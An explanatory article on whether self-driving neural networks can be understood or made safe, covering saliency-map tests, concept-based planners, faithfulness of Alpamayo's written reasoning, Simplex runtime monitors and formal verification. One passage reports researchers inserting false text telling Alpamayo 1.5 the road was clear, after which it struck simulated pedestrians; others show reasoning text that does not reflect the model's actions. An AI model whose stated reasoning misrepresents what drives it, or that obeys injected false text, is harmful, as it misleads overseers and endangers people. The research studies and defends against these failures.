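Waymo's strongest claim is that it tried pure end-to-end systems and found them inadequate. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that they did not meet the company's safety standard at the size of its service. Waymo published neither the standard nor the results alongside this statement. There is some earlier evidence from EMMA, a Waymo research model that turned camera data directly into paths and other driving outputs. Its developers reported weak spatial reasoning and heavy computing requirements, according to Understanding AI. EMMA dates from 2024, so those faults may be weak evidence about the networks that Tesla and Wayve use now.

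Aurora also says it built and extensively tested fully end-to-end systems, and Tesla says one network worked better than its old modules, but neither company gave comparative figures. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles are good evidence that its middle design can work. However, its cars also have lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla's rely on cameras, so a difference in the two fleets' crash rates would not show how much the software's structure contributed.

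Each of these companies would profit if its answer prevailed. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* observed that the safety standards Waymo recommends favour a company with years of testing behind it. Mobileye sells carmakers the kind of system the 2016 theorem supports. Wayve has raised $2.8 billion and wants to license one network to many manufacturers, and a funding announcement on the site of its investor Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan calls end-to-end AI "the industry's chosen path". Waabi raised up to $1 billion in January 2026, including a conditional $250 million from Uber, according to Axios' *Self-driving truck company Waabi raises $1B to expand into robotaxis* (2026). Some investors have not committed to one answer. Uber has backed both Aurora and Waabi, and Nvidia and Volvo's venture fund, which have ties to Aurora, joined Waabi's 2024 funding round.

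Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that end-to-end models should be faster to develop and deploy, but that he wouldn't call either technology safer. To settle the question, researchers would have to test both designs in the same scenes, with the same sensors, training data and onboard computer. They would also have to measure how long engineers take to find the cause of a failure and how often the repair breaks something else. Aurora's case for inspectable parts depends on those two measurements, which a crash count would not include.

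## Do explanations show what a black box is really doing?

When developers can't follow a network's logic, they can look for an explanation of each decision. For driving systems, researchers have tried heat maps over the camera image, named concepts inside the network, and written reasoning.

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what caused the output, and plausible if it convinces a person. Suppose a pedestrian detector has learned to respond to crosswalk stripes instead of people. An explanation that identifies the person as the cause is plausible but unfaithful, and a developer who believes it may not find the fault until the detector misses someone crossing the road elsewhere. The usual test of faithfulness is to change whatever the explanation identifies and see whether the output changes accordingly.

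### Heat maps over an image

A heat map is a post-hoc explanation, which means that a separate method computes it after the network has made its decision. The simplest method measures how much the network's score $S$ for its chosen answer would change if each pixel $x_j$ changed slightly:

$$M_j = \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_j}\right|$$

Pixels with large values appear bright. These maps are speckled and hard to interpret, so researchers developed variants. Grad-CAM uses one of the network's last layers and marks the region that counted most with a soft patch. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it works back from the answer to the pixels, which gives crisp outlines of objects.

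In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the images, and compared their maps with those from properly trained networks. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation gave nearly the same picture after the upper layers had been randomised. Some maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained model. A map that clearly outlines a pedestrian may therefore reflect only the edges in the image, not what the network has learned.

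Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) later concluded that the random-weights test can't rank explanation methods. Randomising the upper layers leaves much of the lower layers' activity intact, so we should expect some similarity between maps.

A method can also pass this test and still do poorly on another. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, deleted the pixels that each method ranked as most important, retrained the network and measured its accuracy. Several popular methods, including plain gradients, were no better than random choice at finding important pixels. Because retraining produces a different network, this test measures which pixels carry useful information, and only indirectly which ones the original network used.

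Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted faults in networks and checked whether explanations exposed them. The explanations did poorly when users didn't already know what the fault was, especially when it was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved more generally that, for sufficiently flexible models, some widely used methods can be no better than guessing at predicting how the output will respond when a feature changes.

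A heat map can still expose a visible, localised fault, such as reliance on the word "portable" in Rudin's chest X-ray example. A map that highlights the pedestrian is only weak evidence that the detector works properly. Rudin argues against attaching explanations to black boxes largely because an explanation may not match what the model does.

### A planner that chooses by named concepts

Engineers can partly close the gap between an explanation and what the model is really doing by making the decision depend on the explanation. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) did this with the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. The team came from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, and *Nature* published a later version in 2026.

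CW-Net modifies a car's planner, which receives a description of the scene, $s$, from a separate perception system. The description includes nearby road users, the map and the route. The original black-box planner has four learned parts:

- a scene encoder $H$ turns the description into a list of numbers, $h = H(s)$
- a generator $G$ proposes candidate paths $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_k$
- a second encoder $E$ combines the scene with each path, $z_i = E(h, \tau_i)$
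- a reward layer $R$ gives each path a score, $r_i = R(z_i)$

The car follows the path with the highest score:

$$\hat\tau = \tau_{\hat\imath}, \qquad \hat\imath = \arg\max_i\, R\bigl(E(h,\tau_i)\bigr)$$

The team had trained this planner on 80 hours of expert human driving, so that paths closer to a human driver's received higher scores.

For CW-Net, they removed $R$ and put two new layers in its place. A concept classifier $C$ turns each $z_i$ into one value per named concept, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". A new reward layer $R'$ scores the path from those values alone:

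$$r'_i = R'\bigl(C(E(h,\tau_i))\bigr)$$

They froze $H$, $G$ and $E$ and trained only $C$ and $R'$, jointly. The classifier learned to match scene-type labels, and the reward layer learned to pick the same path as the black-box planner. A dashboard in the car showed the concept values of the chosen path as percentages.

In simulation on nuPlan, a large collection of recorded driving, the original planner was competitive with the best entries in a public contest, though somewhat weak at starting from a stop. CW-Net scored within 1% of the original planner on every measure. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) gives the same figure for the published version. Tomov works at Motional and was one of the study's senior authors.

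The two planners have similar average scores, but they may choose different paths in some scenes. CW-Net's concepts explain CW-Net's own choices, so engineers who want those explanations have to use CW-Net as the planner.

### Parked cars, a traffic cone and a cyclist

The preprint describes three cases from tests on a closed course or private lot, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. Tomov says the project also collected data on public roads around Las Vegas.

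In the first case, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the dashboard showed a high value for "close to another vehicle". The driver moved the car further from some parked vehicles, the value fell, and the car began to move. This case used a variant of CW-Net in which the classifier ran alongside the planner and did not influence the driving. The explanation was therefore post-hoc, like a heat map, and the evidence for it comes from moving the car, not from the model's design.

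In the second case, the car braked beside a traffic cone every time. The driver blamed the cone, but the concept value for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose just before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place, with nearly identical curves for speed and concept value. This ruled out the cone as the cause and was consistent with the concept-based explanation.

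In the third case, the car stopped safely for a cyclist in every test, but the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver gradually noticed this and began to switch on self-driving from lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked the input features to take cyclists into account. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a rule-based backup had overridden it.

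The car's behaviour gave no sign of this fault. Engineers who believed that the planner and the backup each missed one cyclist in 1,000, independently, would expect both to miss only one in a million. If the planner ignores every cyclist, both miss one in 1,000. Thirty test runs would be unlikely to reveal the difference, because the backup alone has a 97% chance of stopping the car every time.

The low concept value suggested a fault but did not prove one, since it could also have meant that the classifier had failed to recognise the situation. The team needed the later analysis to find the real cause. Logging each time the backup overruled the planner would have given a more direct warning without a concept layer. But nobody seems to have been looking for these overrides, and the dashboard gave the driver a reason to be careful before anyone had found the fault.

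The preprint also reports an online study in which 120 people saw the events from the three cases, followed by either CW-Net's explanation or a generic one, and rated how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken first belief. The average rating was much lower with CW-Net's explanations (3.37) than with the generic ones (5.46). MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes larger online studies for the published version, which used real driving situations from Las Vegas. In those studies, the explanations significantly improved people's predictions of what the car would do.

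The 120-person study used three cases in which the explanation was useful and the driver was wrong. It therefore shows that people accept a good explanation, but not how often the explanations are good or whether people would reject a bad one.

### When the label is usually wrong

In the preprint, the concept classifier had an average precision of 23% and an average recall of 77% on scenes held out of training. On average, then, fewer than a quarter of its detections were correct, but it found about three quarters of the real cases. High precision is difficult for rare concepts. If a cyclist is nearby in 5% of scenes and the classifier detects 77% of them, false alarms in only 14% of the other scenes reduce precision to about 23%. The published version may do better, since MIT News reports that the team trained its classifier on 130 million labelled examples.

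Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the reward layer receives only concept values. The values do affect what the car does, but their names may be inaccurate. A rise in the value called "approaching stopped vehicle" can cause the car to brake even if the value mostly rises for other reasons. The explanation then identifies the right part of the network but describes it incorrectly.

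In the traffic cone case, the team concluded that the planner had hallucinated a stopped vehicle, but the test showed only that the value rose at that spot with or without the cone, and nobody identified the cause. Kenny and colleagues accept that CW-Net can link a scene to a type of training scene without explaining why the network made the link. An engineer needs that explanation to fix the braking.

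Developers could test the name directly by placing a stopped vehicle in many simulated scenes, removing it and recording how the value changes. If the value responds strongly to the vehicle and little to anything else, the name is accurate.

### Information hidden in concept values

Concept values can also carry information unrelated to their names, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose a braking system decides when to brake using only one concept, "pedestrian ahead", with a value between 0 and 1. The network could learn to output 0.93 for a pedestrian on a dry road and 0.97 for one on a wet road, and the next layer could learn to brake earlier at 0.97. A developer would read both values as "yes" and miss that the car was responding to the road surface.

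Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, explain why this happens. When engineers train the concept layer and the decision layer together, they typically minimise

$$\lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{concepts}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{decision}}$$

where the first term penalises wrong concepts and the second penalises wrong decisions. Extra information in the concept values reduces the second term and barely affects the first, so training rewards it. Parisini and colleagues demonstrated this with two yes-or-no concepts and the task of answering "yes" if either was true. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the value for the first concept strongly predicted both the final answer and the second concept.

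Even accurate concepts can leak, so a good score on concept labels doesn't rule it out. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as surplus accuracy:

$$\Lambda = \max\bigl(\text{accuracy of the model} - \text{best accuracy possible from the true concepts},\; 0\bigr)$$

If the true concepts allow at most 85% correct decisions and the model reaches 91%, 6 percentage points must come from information that the concept names don't cover. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a related test. The test starts with the concepts that should matter least to the decision and checks whether the model's values for them predict the decision better than the true labels do.

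Leakage also undermines human corrections. Named concepts are attractive partly because a person who sees a wrong value can change it and get a better decision. But if the wrong value also contained hidden information, changing it removes that information, and the decision may get worse.

CW-Net's design makes some leakage hard to avoid. The reward layer has to choose among several paths through the same scene, using only each path's concept values. Identical values would give every path the same score, so the layer's choice must depend on small differences between them. A label such as "close to cyclist" describes the scene and doesn't explain those differences. Kenny and colleagues kept driving performance within 1% of the original planner's, which suggests that the concept values pass a good deal of information to the reward layer.

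The usual remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before it reaches the decision layer, and to train the two layers separately. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this rounding as an improvised limit on the information the decision layer receives. The limit would be severe in a planner, because ten yes-or-no concepts allow only 1,024 combinations, and most paths through one scene would share the same combination and get the same score.

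Some designers instead add an open side channel. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) writes such models as $f(\hat c, \psi(x))$, where $\hat c$ holds the named concepts and $\psi(x)$ holds unnamed features of the input. This preserves accuracy and makes it explicit that the concepts alone don't determine the decision. But the decision may then depend mostly on $\psi(x)$, in which case the concepts explain little of it.

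### How Alpamayo produces its text and its path

Written reasoning has the same difficulty. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models take in camera images, write a short account of what the car should do and why, and output a path. NVIDIA promotes the explanations as a way to help with safety audits and build public trust.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) sets out the design. The model processes its information in a fixed order, with each item depending on those before it:

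$$[\,\text{images},\ \text{recent motion},\ \text{reasoning},\ \text{path}\,]$$

A vision-language model writes the reasoning one piece at a time, for example that the car should stop because a pedestrian is on the crosswalk. A separate decoder then produces the path as 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, at ten per second. It starts from random noise $a_0$ and refines it in ten steps:

$$a_{t+0.1} = a_t + 0.1\; v(a_t,\, o,\, \text{reasoning})$$

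Here $v$ is a learned correction, and $o$ stands for the images and the car's recent motion. Because $o$ appears in the formula, the decoder can use the images directly and doesn't depend on the text for information about the scene.

NVIDIA trained the model on 700,000 video segments with reasoning attached. Each piece of reasoning names a driving decision from a fixed list and causes that were visible before the car acted. A further stage of training rewarded good reasoning, a good path and agreement between the two. To check agreement, a program converts the path into simple actions such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate" and compares them with the text. The agreement reward is 1 if both steering and speed match, and 0 otherwise. This stage of training raised NVIDIA's measure of consistency by 37%.

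Training with reasoning also improved driving. On difficult scenes, the average error of the best of six predicted paths fell from 0.99 to 0.87 metres. The car left the road in 11% of 75 simulated scenes, down from 17%. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, a change well within the margin of error.

These gains don't show that the text explains why the model chose its path. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. Learning to write about pedestrians may make a network better at noticing them, whether or not what it writes while driving affects its path.

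Their strictest definition requires the path to depend on the scene only through the text. If someone changes "keep lane" to "turn right" in the text, the car must turn right, whatever the cameras show. No model with Alpamayo's design can meet this standard, and it's doubtful that one should. A sentence like "nudge left to pass the stopped truck" doesn't contain enough information to determine 128 numbers, so the decoder has to get the rest from the images.

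### Does the text steer the car?

Early evidence suggested that explanations don't show what a black box is really doing. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained driving models with and without written reasoning, found that models could still plan well without it, and proposed that the reasoning was a by-product of planning. But comparing separately trained models doesn't show whether a particular model uses its own written reasoning.

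To find out, researchers have to change the text and keep everything else fixed. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They deleted the reasoning, replaced the decision with one from another scene, or rewrote it as a different decision, and measured how far the path moved. They subtracted the movement caused by a harmless rewording, since a model may react to any change in wording. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras. The table gives the average distance in metres between the old and new paths on 349 real driving events.

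| Model | Delete the text | Decision from another scene | Rewritten decision | Blank the cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

Deleting the reasoning text affected AutoVLA, a model from another group, more than putting a wrong decision in it, so having some text matters more for this model than what the text means. Alpamayo 1.5 was affected more by wrong decisions, which moved its path by up to a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did. Deleting its text moved the path no more than a harmless rewording did. The images apparently contain enough information for the model to find much the same path without any text, so its reasoning has most influence when it conflicts with what the cameras show.

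Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models' paths matched their text. When AutoVLA's text named a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes from another dataset. For Alpamayo 1.5 the figure was 71 of 155, no better than chance. The test may be unfair to Alpamayo, because its list of decisions includes the "nudge", a brief shift to pass an obstacle, after which the car may return to the middle of its lane. The side where the path ends then depends more on the bend of the road than on the nudge. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) points to the same general difficulty, since the text often describes a move relative to the scene while the path is a list of raw coordinates. A fairer test would compare the path with the lane or with the obstacle the car is passing.

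They then edited objects out of the images. The new text no longer mentioned the removed objects, which is encouraging, but the new path didn't always match the manoeuvre in the new text.

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber AV Labs (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5. They inserted text into the models in the CARLA simulator. On an empty road, text about a car ahead shortened the path that Alpamayo 1.5 planned for the next two seconds by 0.39 metres on average, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When they inserted the braking text at every step, the car had covered 20 metres less than normal after six seconds. Alpamayo-R1's responses were three to five times weaker. The public version of R1 lacks the extra training that rewards agreement between text and path, so that training probably strengthened the link.

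The two studies differ less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that the meaning of the text affects Alpamayo 1.5, and Manalu and colleagues also found that the images matter far more. The model was trained on real roads, so CARLA's artificial images probably weakened its vision and increased the influence of the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the effects they measured as an upper limit.

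Their results for ORION, a model trained on CARLA data, show that agreement between text and action proves little. Within 10 metres of a crossing pedestrian, ORION's text and driving agreed 92% of the time, against 47% for Alpamayo 1.5. But when the team inserted a text that had made ORION brake, shuffling its words into nonsense did not change the effect. A string that only repeated the word "depicts" had almost twice the effect. ORION's text and driving agree because both depend on the same images. At least part of Alpamayo's disagreement was harmless, because its text still included instructions to brake after the car had slowed to a crawl.

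Foutter and colleagues make the same point formally. They prove that faithfulness requires consistent reasoning, but a model can write perfectly consistent text and compute its path some other way. They also examined 200 Alpamayo examples from before and after the final stage of training. Paths often improved even when the text was unchanged or worse, but this is modest evidence because a single annotator judged the texts.

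When a model's explanation text does steer the car, false text can cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues placed obstacles in front of Alpamayo 1.5 and repeatedly inserted a message that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The car always stopped without the message, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. It still stopped for a car blocking the lane, which is much easier to see. ORION's meaningless text would be less likely to cause such a crash, but it is useless as an explanation.

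False statements in Alpamayo 1.5's written reasoning can also impair its driving. On a quiet suburban route in the simulator, the car got stuck in all four attempts while the text described speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When the team replaced the text with an instruction to accelerate, the car finished the route every time. In this case, the written reasoning showed why the car got stuck, because the false text was holding it back. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a safe system may need a way to catch such false statements before they reach the path decoder.

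## Can a model that nobody can read still be made safe?

Developers who can't read a driving network or rely on its explanations can still make a case for the car's safety. They can add a simpler component that can override the network, prove that certain inputs never lead to certain outputs, or drive the car far enough to measure how often it crashes.

### A simple controller on standby

A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches a predictor in use and can overrule or stop it. The best-known design is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version that Sha helped develop.

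Simplex uses two controllers, a complex one that performs well but that nobody can verify, and a simple one that engineers can verify. The complex controller normally runs the system. A monitor checks how close the system is to an unsafe state and switches to the simple controller while there is still time to avoid it. If the simple controller can only brake, at 7 metres per second squared, a car moving at 20 metres per second needs about 29 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch before the gap to an obstacle shrinks to 29 metres plus the distance the car travels before the brakes respond.

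The guarantee depends only on the simple controller and the switching rule, so the complex controller can be any neural network. But the monitor needs the positions of obstacles, and in a self-driving car a neural network usually detects them. If the monitor used that network's list of objects, it would not account for a pedestrian the network had missed.

Perception Simplex, an earlier design by some of the same researchers, therefore gives the monitor its own detector, a conventional program that groups lidar points into obstacles. The researchers derived a condition under which it always detects an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$:

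$$y \ge kx + b$$

Here $k$ and $b$ depend on the lidar and the program's settings. If $k$ is 0.01 and $b$ is 0.2 metres, the program always detects a half-metre obstacle within 30 metres, but a 30-centimetre one only within 10 metres. If the lidar scans twice a second, the car may travel for half a second before the next scan. To be sure of stopping in time, it can therefore go no faster than about 17 metres per second (39 mph) for the taller obstacle and about 9 metres per second (20 mph) for the shorter one.

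Such a monitor detects obstacles without classifying them. This might have helped in Tempe, where Uber's software kept relabelling the woman and discarding her tracking history. But the guarantee assumes that obstacles are stationary or moving away, and she was crossing the road. Bansal and colleagues describe crossing traffic as an open problem.

### Letting the two layers exchange information

Perception Simplex can respond only with a full stop and has no lane information, so it may stop the car for a harmless object in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex reduces this problem by letting the learned driving system and the verified safety layer exchange information.

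When the safety layer rejects a planned action, it sends back the reason, such as the position of an obstacle, and requests a new plan. If the new plan passes the check, the car follows it. Otherwise the safety layer brakes. Both outcomes are safe if the check never approves an unsafe action and the car always starts from a state in which braking works.

The safety layer can also use the learned system's lane detector. Safety standards normally forbid this because engineers can't verify the output that a learned component sends to the safety layer. Bansal and colleagues argue that it is acceptable if the lane detector and the learned obstacle detector don't depend on each other's output. If only the obstacle detector fails, the detected lanes are still correct and the safety layer still works.

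If both fail, using the lane detector makes things worse. Let $f_1$ be the chance that a lane fault alone causes a crash, $f_2$ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and $f_3$ the chance that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. The chance of a crash is then

$$f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3$$

With invented values of 10%, 90% and 50%, the designs compare as follows.

| What fails | Learned system alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
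|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detector only | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Obstacle and lane detectors | 91% | 10% | 50.5% |

Bansal and colleagues treat a double failure as outside the guarantee of either design. But in their main experiment, a single end-to-end network predicted both obstacles and lanes from the same camera and lidar data. Low sun or a fault in the network's early layers could affect both outputs at once, so double failures may not be rare.

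The experiment took place in the CARLA simulator, in daylight and without traffic. The team made the learned driver miss a parked obstacle by replaying the driver's actions from an empty road. They ran each design ten times with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with it in the next lane.

| Design | Obstacle in lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in next lane: routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
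|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

A car that completes only one in ten harmless routes would be useless as a taxi. The lane detector fixed most of this problem by letting the safety layer ease off the accelerator instead of braking for objects in the next lane. This is riskier, though, when the object is a person about to step into the car's lane.

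Neither design got past the obstacle in its own lane, because the simulation ended when the car stopped. The driving network couldn't accept constraints from the safety layer, so the team tested that link with a different simulator and planner. The planner changed lanes in time in 29 of 39 runs. Nobody has yet tested both links in one system.

### Correcting the perception system's output

Engineers can correct the information a controller receives instead of replacing the controller. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) does this for a simulated cruise control that also keeps the car in its lane. Neural networks estimate the car's position and heading in its lane and its distance to the car ahead, and a conventional controller steers and brakes. Miao and colleagues treat the networks as black boxes.

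Researchers drove a simulated car for three hours on three kinds of road in 20 kinds of weather, and recorded 5,000 pairs of estimated and true values. They used these pairs to train a small additional network that turns an estimate into a set of true situations that could have produced it. While driving, the controller acts on the riskiest situation in the set. If the estimated gap is 40 metres and the set runs from 25 to 45, the car behaves as if the gap were 25.

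The safety argument assumes that the set contains the true situation, and that any action safe in a riskier situation is also safe in a less risky one. The second assumption is reasonable for braking, since a car that brakes enough for a 25-metre gap has braked enough for a 40-metre one. It is doubtful for steering, because the set may include positions on both sides of the lane's centre. The riskiest position may then be far to the left when the car is actually on the right, and steering right to correct for it would push the car towards the edge.

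Miao and colleagues tested 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the real networks, the car crashed or left its lane in all 45 scenarios with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of these safe (73%), and these runs took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. The correction also slowed the car by 1% to 5% in clear weather, when the car didn't need it.

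In the logs of the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe, the true situation had fallen outside the set. On test data, the set contained the true situation 91.2% of the time. The correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one controller but only six of 15 with another, so the 73% average over the three controllers would probably change with others. The correcting network is also a black box trained on recorded weather. In conditions unlike those records, its sets could be wrong without warning, as conformal prediction sets can be.

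### Monitors that read a network's internals

Some monitors examine the network's internal activity while it runs, and others use only its inputs and outputs. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) notes that monitors that use the internal activity are often more accurate, but may need too much memory and computation for a vehicle's computer. Such monitors can also be impossible to build, because carmakers buy many learned components from suppliers who don't reveal the weights or training data.

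Sharifi and colleagues therefore built a monitor that doesn't need the model's internals. It forecasts how close the vehicle will come to breaking a safety rule, whereas most monitors try to detect mistakes, many of which are harmless. A car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck, for example, does no harm if it keeps a safe distance. In one of their two test cases, a network steers an aircraft along a runway and must keep it within 5 metres of the centreline. The monitor takes the network's recent outputs, the conditions and the aircraft's recent distance from the line, and predicts a range of future distances. If the average forecast is 3 metres but the cautious end of the range is 5.2, it raises a warning.

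Experiments totaling more than 7,500 GPU hours suggest that this kind of forecast works, including for a lane-keeping car. But the forecaster is itself a deep network. Engineers can measure how often it is right, but they can't verify it as they would a Simplex safety controller.

A monitor probably benefits more from its own source of information about its surroundings than from access to the detector's internals. If the detector has discarded a pedestrian's faint outline, neither its outputs nor its internal features can reveal the pedestrian. The runway monitor has independent information because engineers can measure the distance from the centreline by GPS, and Perception Simplex gets it from a separate lidar program. Waymo's validation layer, which checks every planned path, would have it only if the layer detects objects itself. A second detector that uses the same sensor shares that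 sensor's faults, and Bansal and colleagues assume that every sensor works.

### Proving what a network will never do

Formal verification can prove that a network has a property for every input in a chosen range, usually infinitely many, while testing checks only a finite number. Engineers specify the range and the property, and a program searches for a counterexample, an input in the range for which the network breaks the property. If the program shows that none exists, it has proved the property for the whole range.

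This is possible because many networks consist of simple steps. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and often applies a function called ReLU, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Consider a tiny network that converts the distance $d$ to an obstacle, in metres, into a braking percentage:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, d-10), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, d-30), \qquad \text{brake} = 100 - 5h_1 + 5h_2$$

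Engineers want to prove that the car brakes at 70% or more whenever the obstacle is within 15 metres. In that range, $h_2$ is always zero. If $d$ is at most 10, $h_1$ is also zero and the car brakes at 100%. If $d$ is between 10 and 15, braking falls in a straight line from 100% to 75%. These two cases cover every distance in the range, so the property holds.

Each ReLU unit can be either on or off, so verifying a network with $n$ units may mean checking up to $2^n$ cases. With 300 units that is about $10^{90}$, far too many to go through. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that the general verification problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every instance quickly. Their program, also called Reluplex, avoids most of the cases. It lets units temporarily break the ReLU rule while it searches for a counterexample, repairs them one at a time, and splits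 a unit into on and off cases only when repairs aren't enough.

Katz and colleagues applied their verification method to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The prototype consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each. The networks receive the speed and course of the aircraft and of any intruder, and either advise a turn or report "clear of conflict". They proved, for example, that a network always reports clear of conflict when the intruder is far enough away, and never does when the intruder is close and on a collision course. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs leave the advice unchanged. Earlier tools had verified only networks with 10 to 20 units in a single hidden layer.

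Nobody could read those 300 units and see that the networks had these properties, so verification shows something that inspection can't. The proofs are about the networks' advice, but they don't show that an aircraft following it will avoid a collision, and they assume that the sensors report the intruder's position correctly.

### What verifiers can handle now

Newer tools replace much of the case-splitting with bounds. They calculate lower and upper limits on each unit's value across the whole input range and carry these limits forward to the output. In the braking example, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 5 for distances up to 15 metres, so braking can't fall below 100 − 25 = 75%, and one pass proves the property.

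The bounds become loose over a wider range. For distances up to 40 metres, $h_1$ can reach 30 and $h_2$ can be as low as 0, which gives a lower limit of −50% braking. The true minimum is 0%, because $h_1$ and $h_2$ can't take those values at the same distance. The tools therefore track how the units vary together and split the range where the bounds are still too loose. The winner of the 2026 verification competition, α,β-CROWN, does this on a graphics processor.

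*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports 13 tools from 11 teams, up from eight teams in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025). The test networks range from the ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 weights each, to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million, and include a vision transformer. The time limits for all the questions about one set of networks total at most six hours, enough for, say, 100 questions of 3.6 minutes each.

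The tools can't necessarily settle every question about a network on the list. They get no points when they run out of time, and the difficulty depends on the width of the input range as well as the number of weights. Bansal and colleagues consider that formal verification takes too much computation for the large networks in current self-driving systems. Some vision-language models that researchers have tested for driving have up to about 10 billion weights, roughly 70 times as many as VGG-16.

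Verification tools can also be wrong. The competition for these tools gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce the input that causes it. Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but a car's computer rounds numbers, so an output very close to a limit may end up on the wrong side of it. Engineers can reduce this risk by proving the property with a margin.

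Even with faster tools, engineers still have to state the property they want to prove. They can write down "close and on a collision course" as a range of distances, angles and speeds, but, as Salay and Czarnecki pointed out, they can't do the same for "an image containing a pedestrian". Instead, they usually prove that every image that differs from a given photograph by no more than a small amount per pixel gets the same label. That covers an astronomical number of images, but they all look like the same photograph to a person, and none shows the pedestrian one step to the left. If the network misses the pedestrian in the original photograph, the proof only establishes that it misses the pedestrian in all of them.

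Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that almost no network will withstand every small change to every input. They consider it more useful to estimate what share of small changes to an input cause a mistake, and to weight that share by how often the system meets that kind of input. The result is a probability rather than a proof, and it can be compared with the risk people are prepared to accept.

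Formal verification therefore works best on components with a few meaningful inputs, which is also where readable models work best. It lets engineers use a small neural network there instead of a tree or a curve. It can also check a Simplex safety controller if that controller is a small network.

### Evidence from miles driven

A company can also measure safety by counting crashes, without knowing how the network works. US drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than theirs. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. When the RAND Corporation published *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), Google's test fleet of 55 vehicles had driven about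 1.3 million miles.

That figure assumes a perfect record, and stronger claims need far more driving:

| Claim | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate is no higher than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate is 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million |

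Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release. They also noted that better cars are harder to assess because they fail less often.

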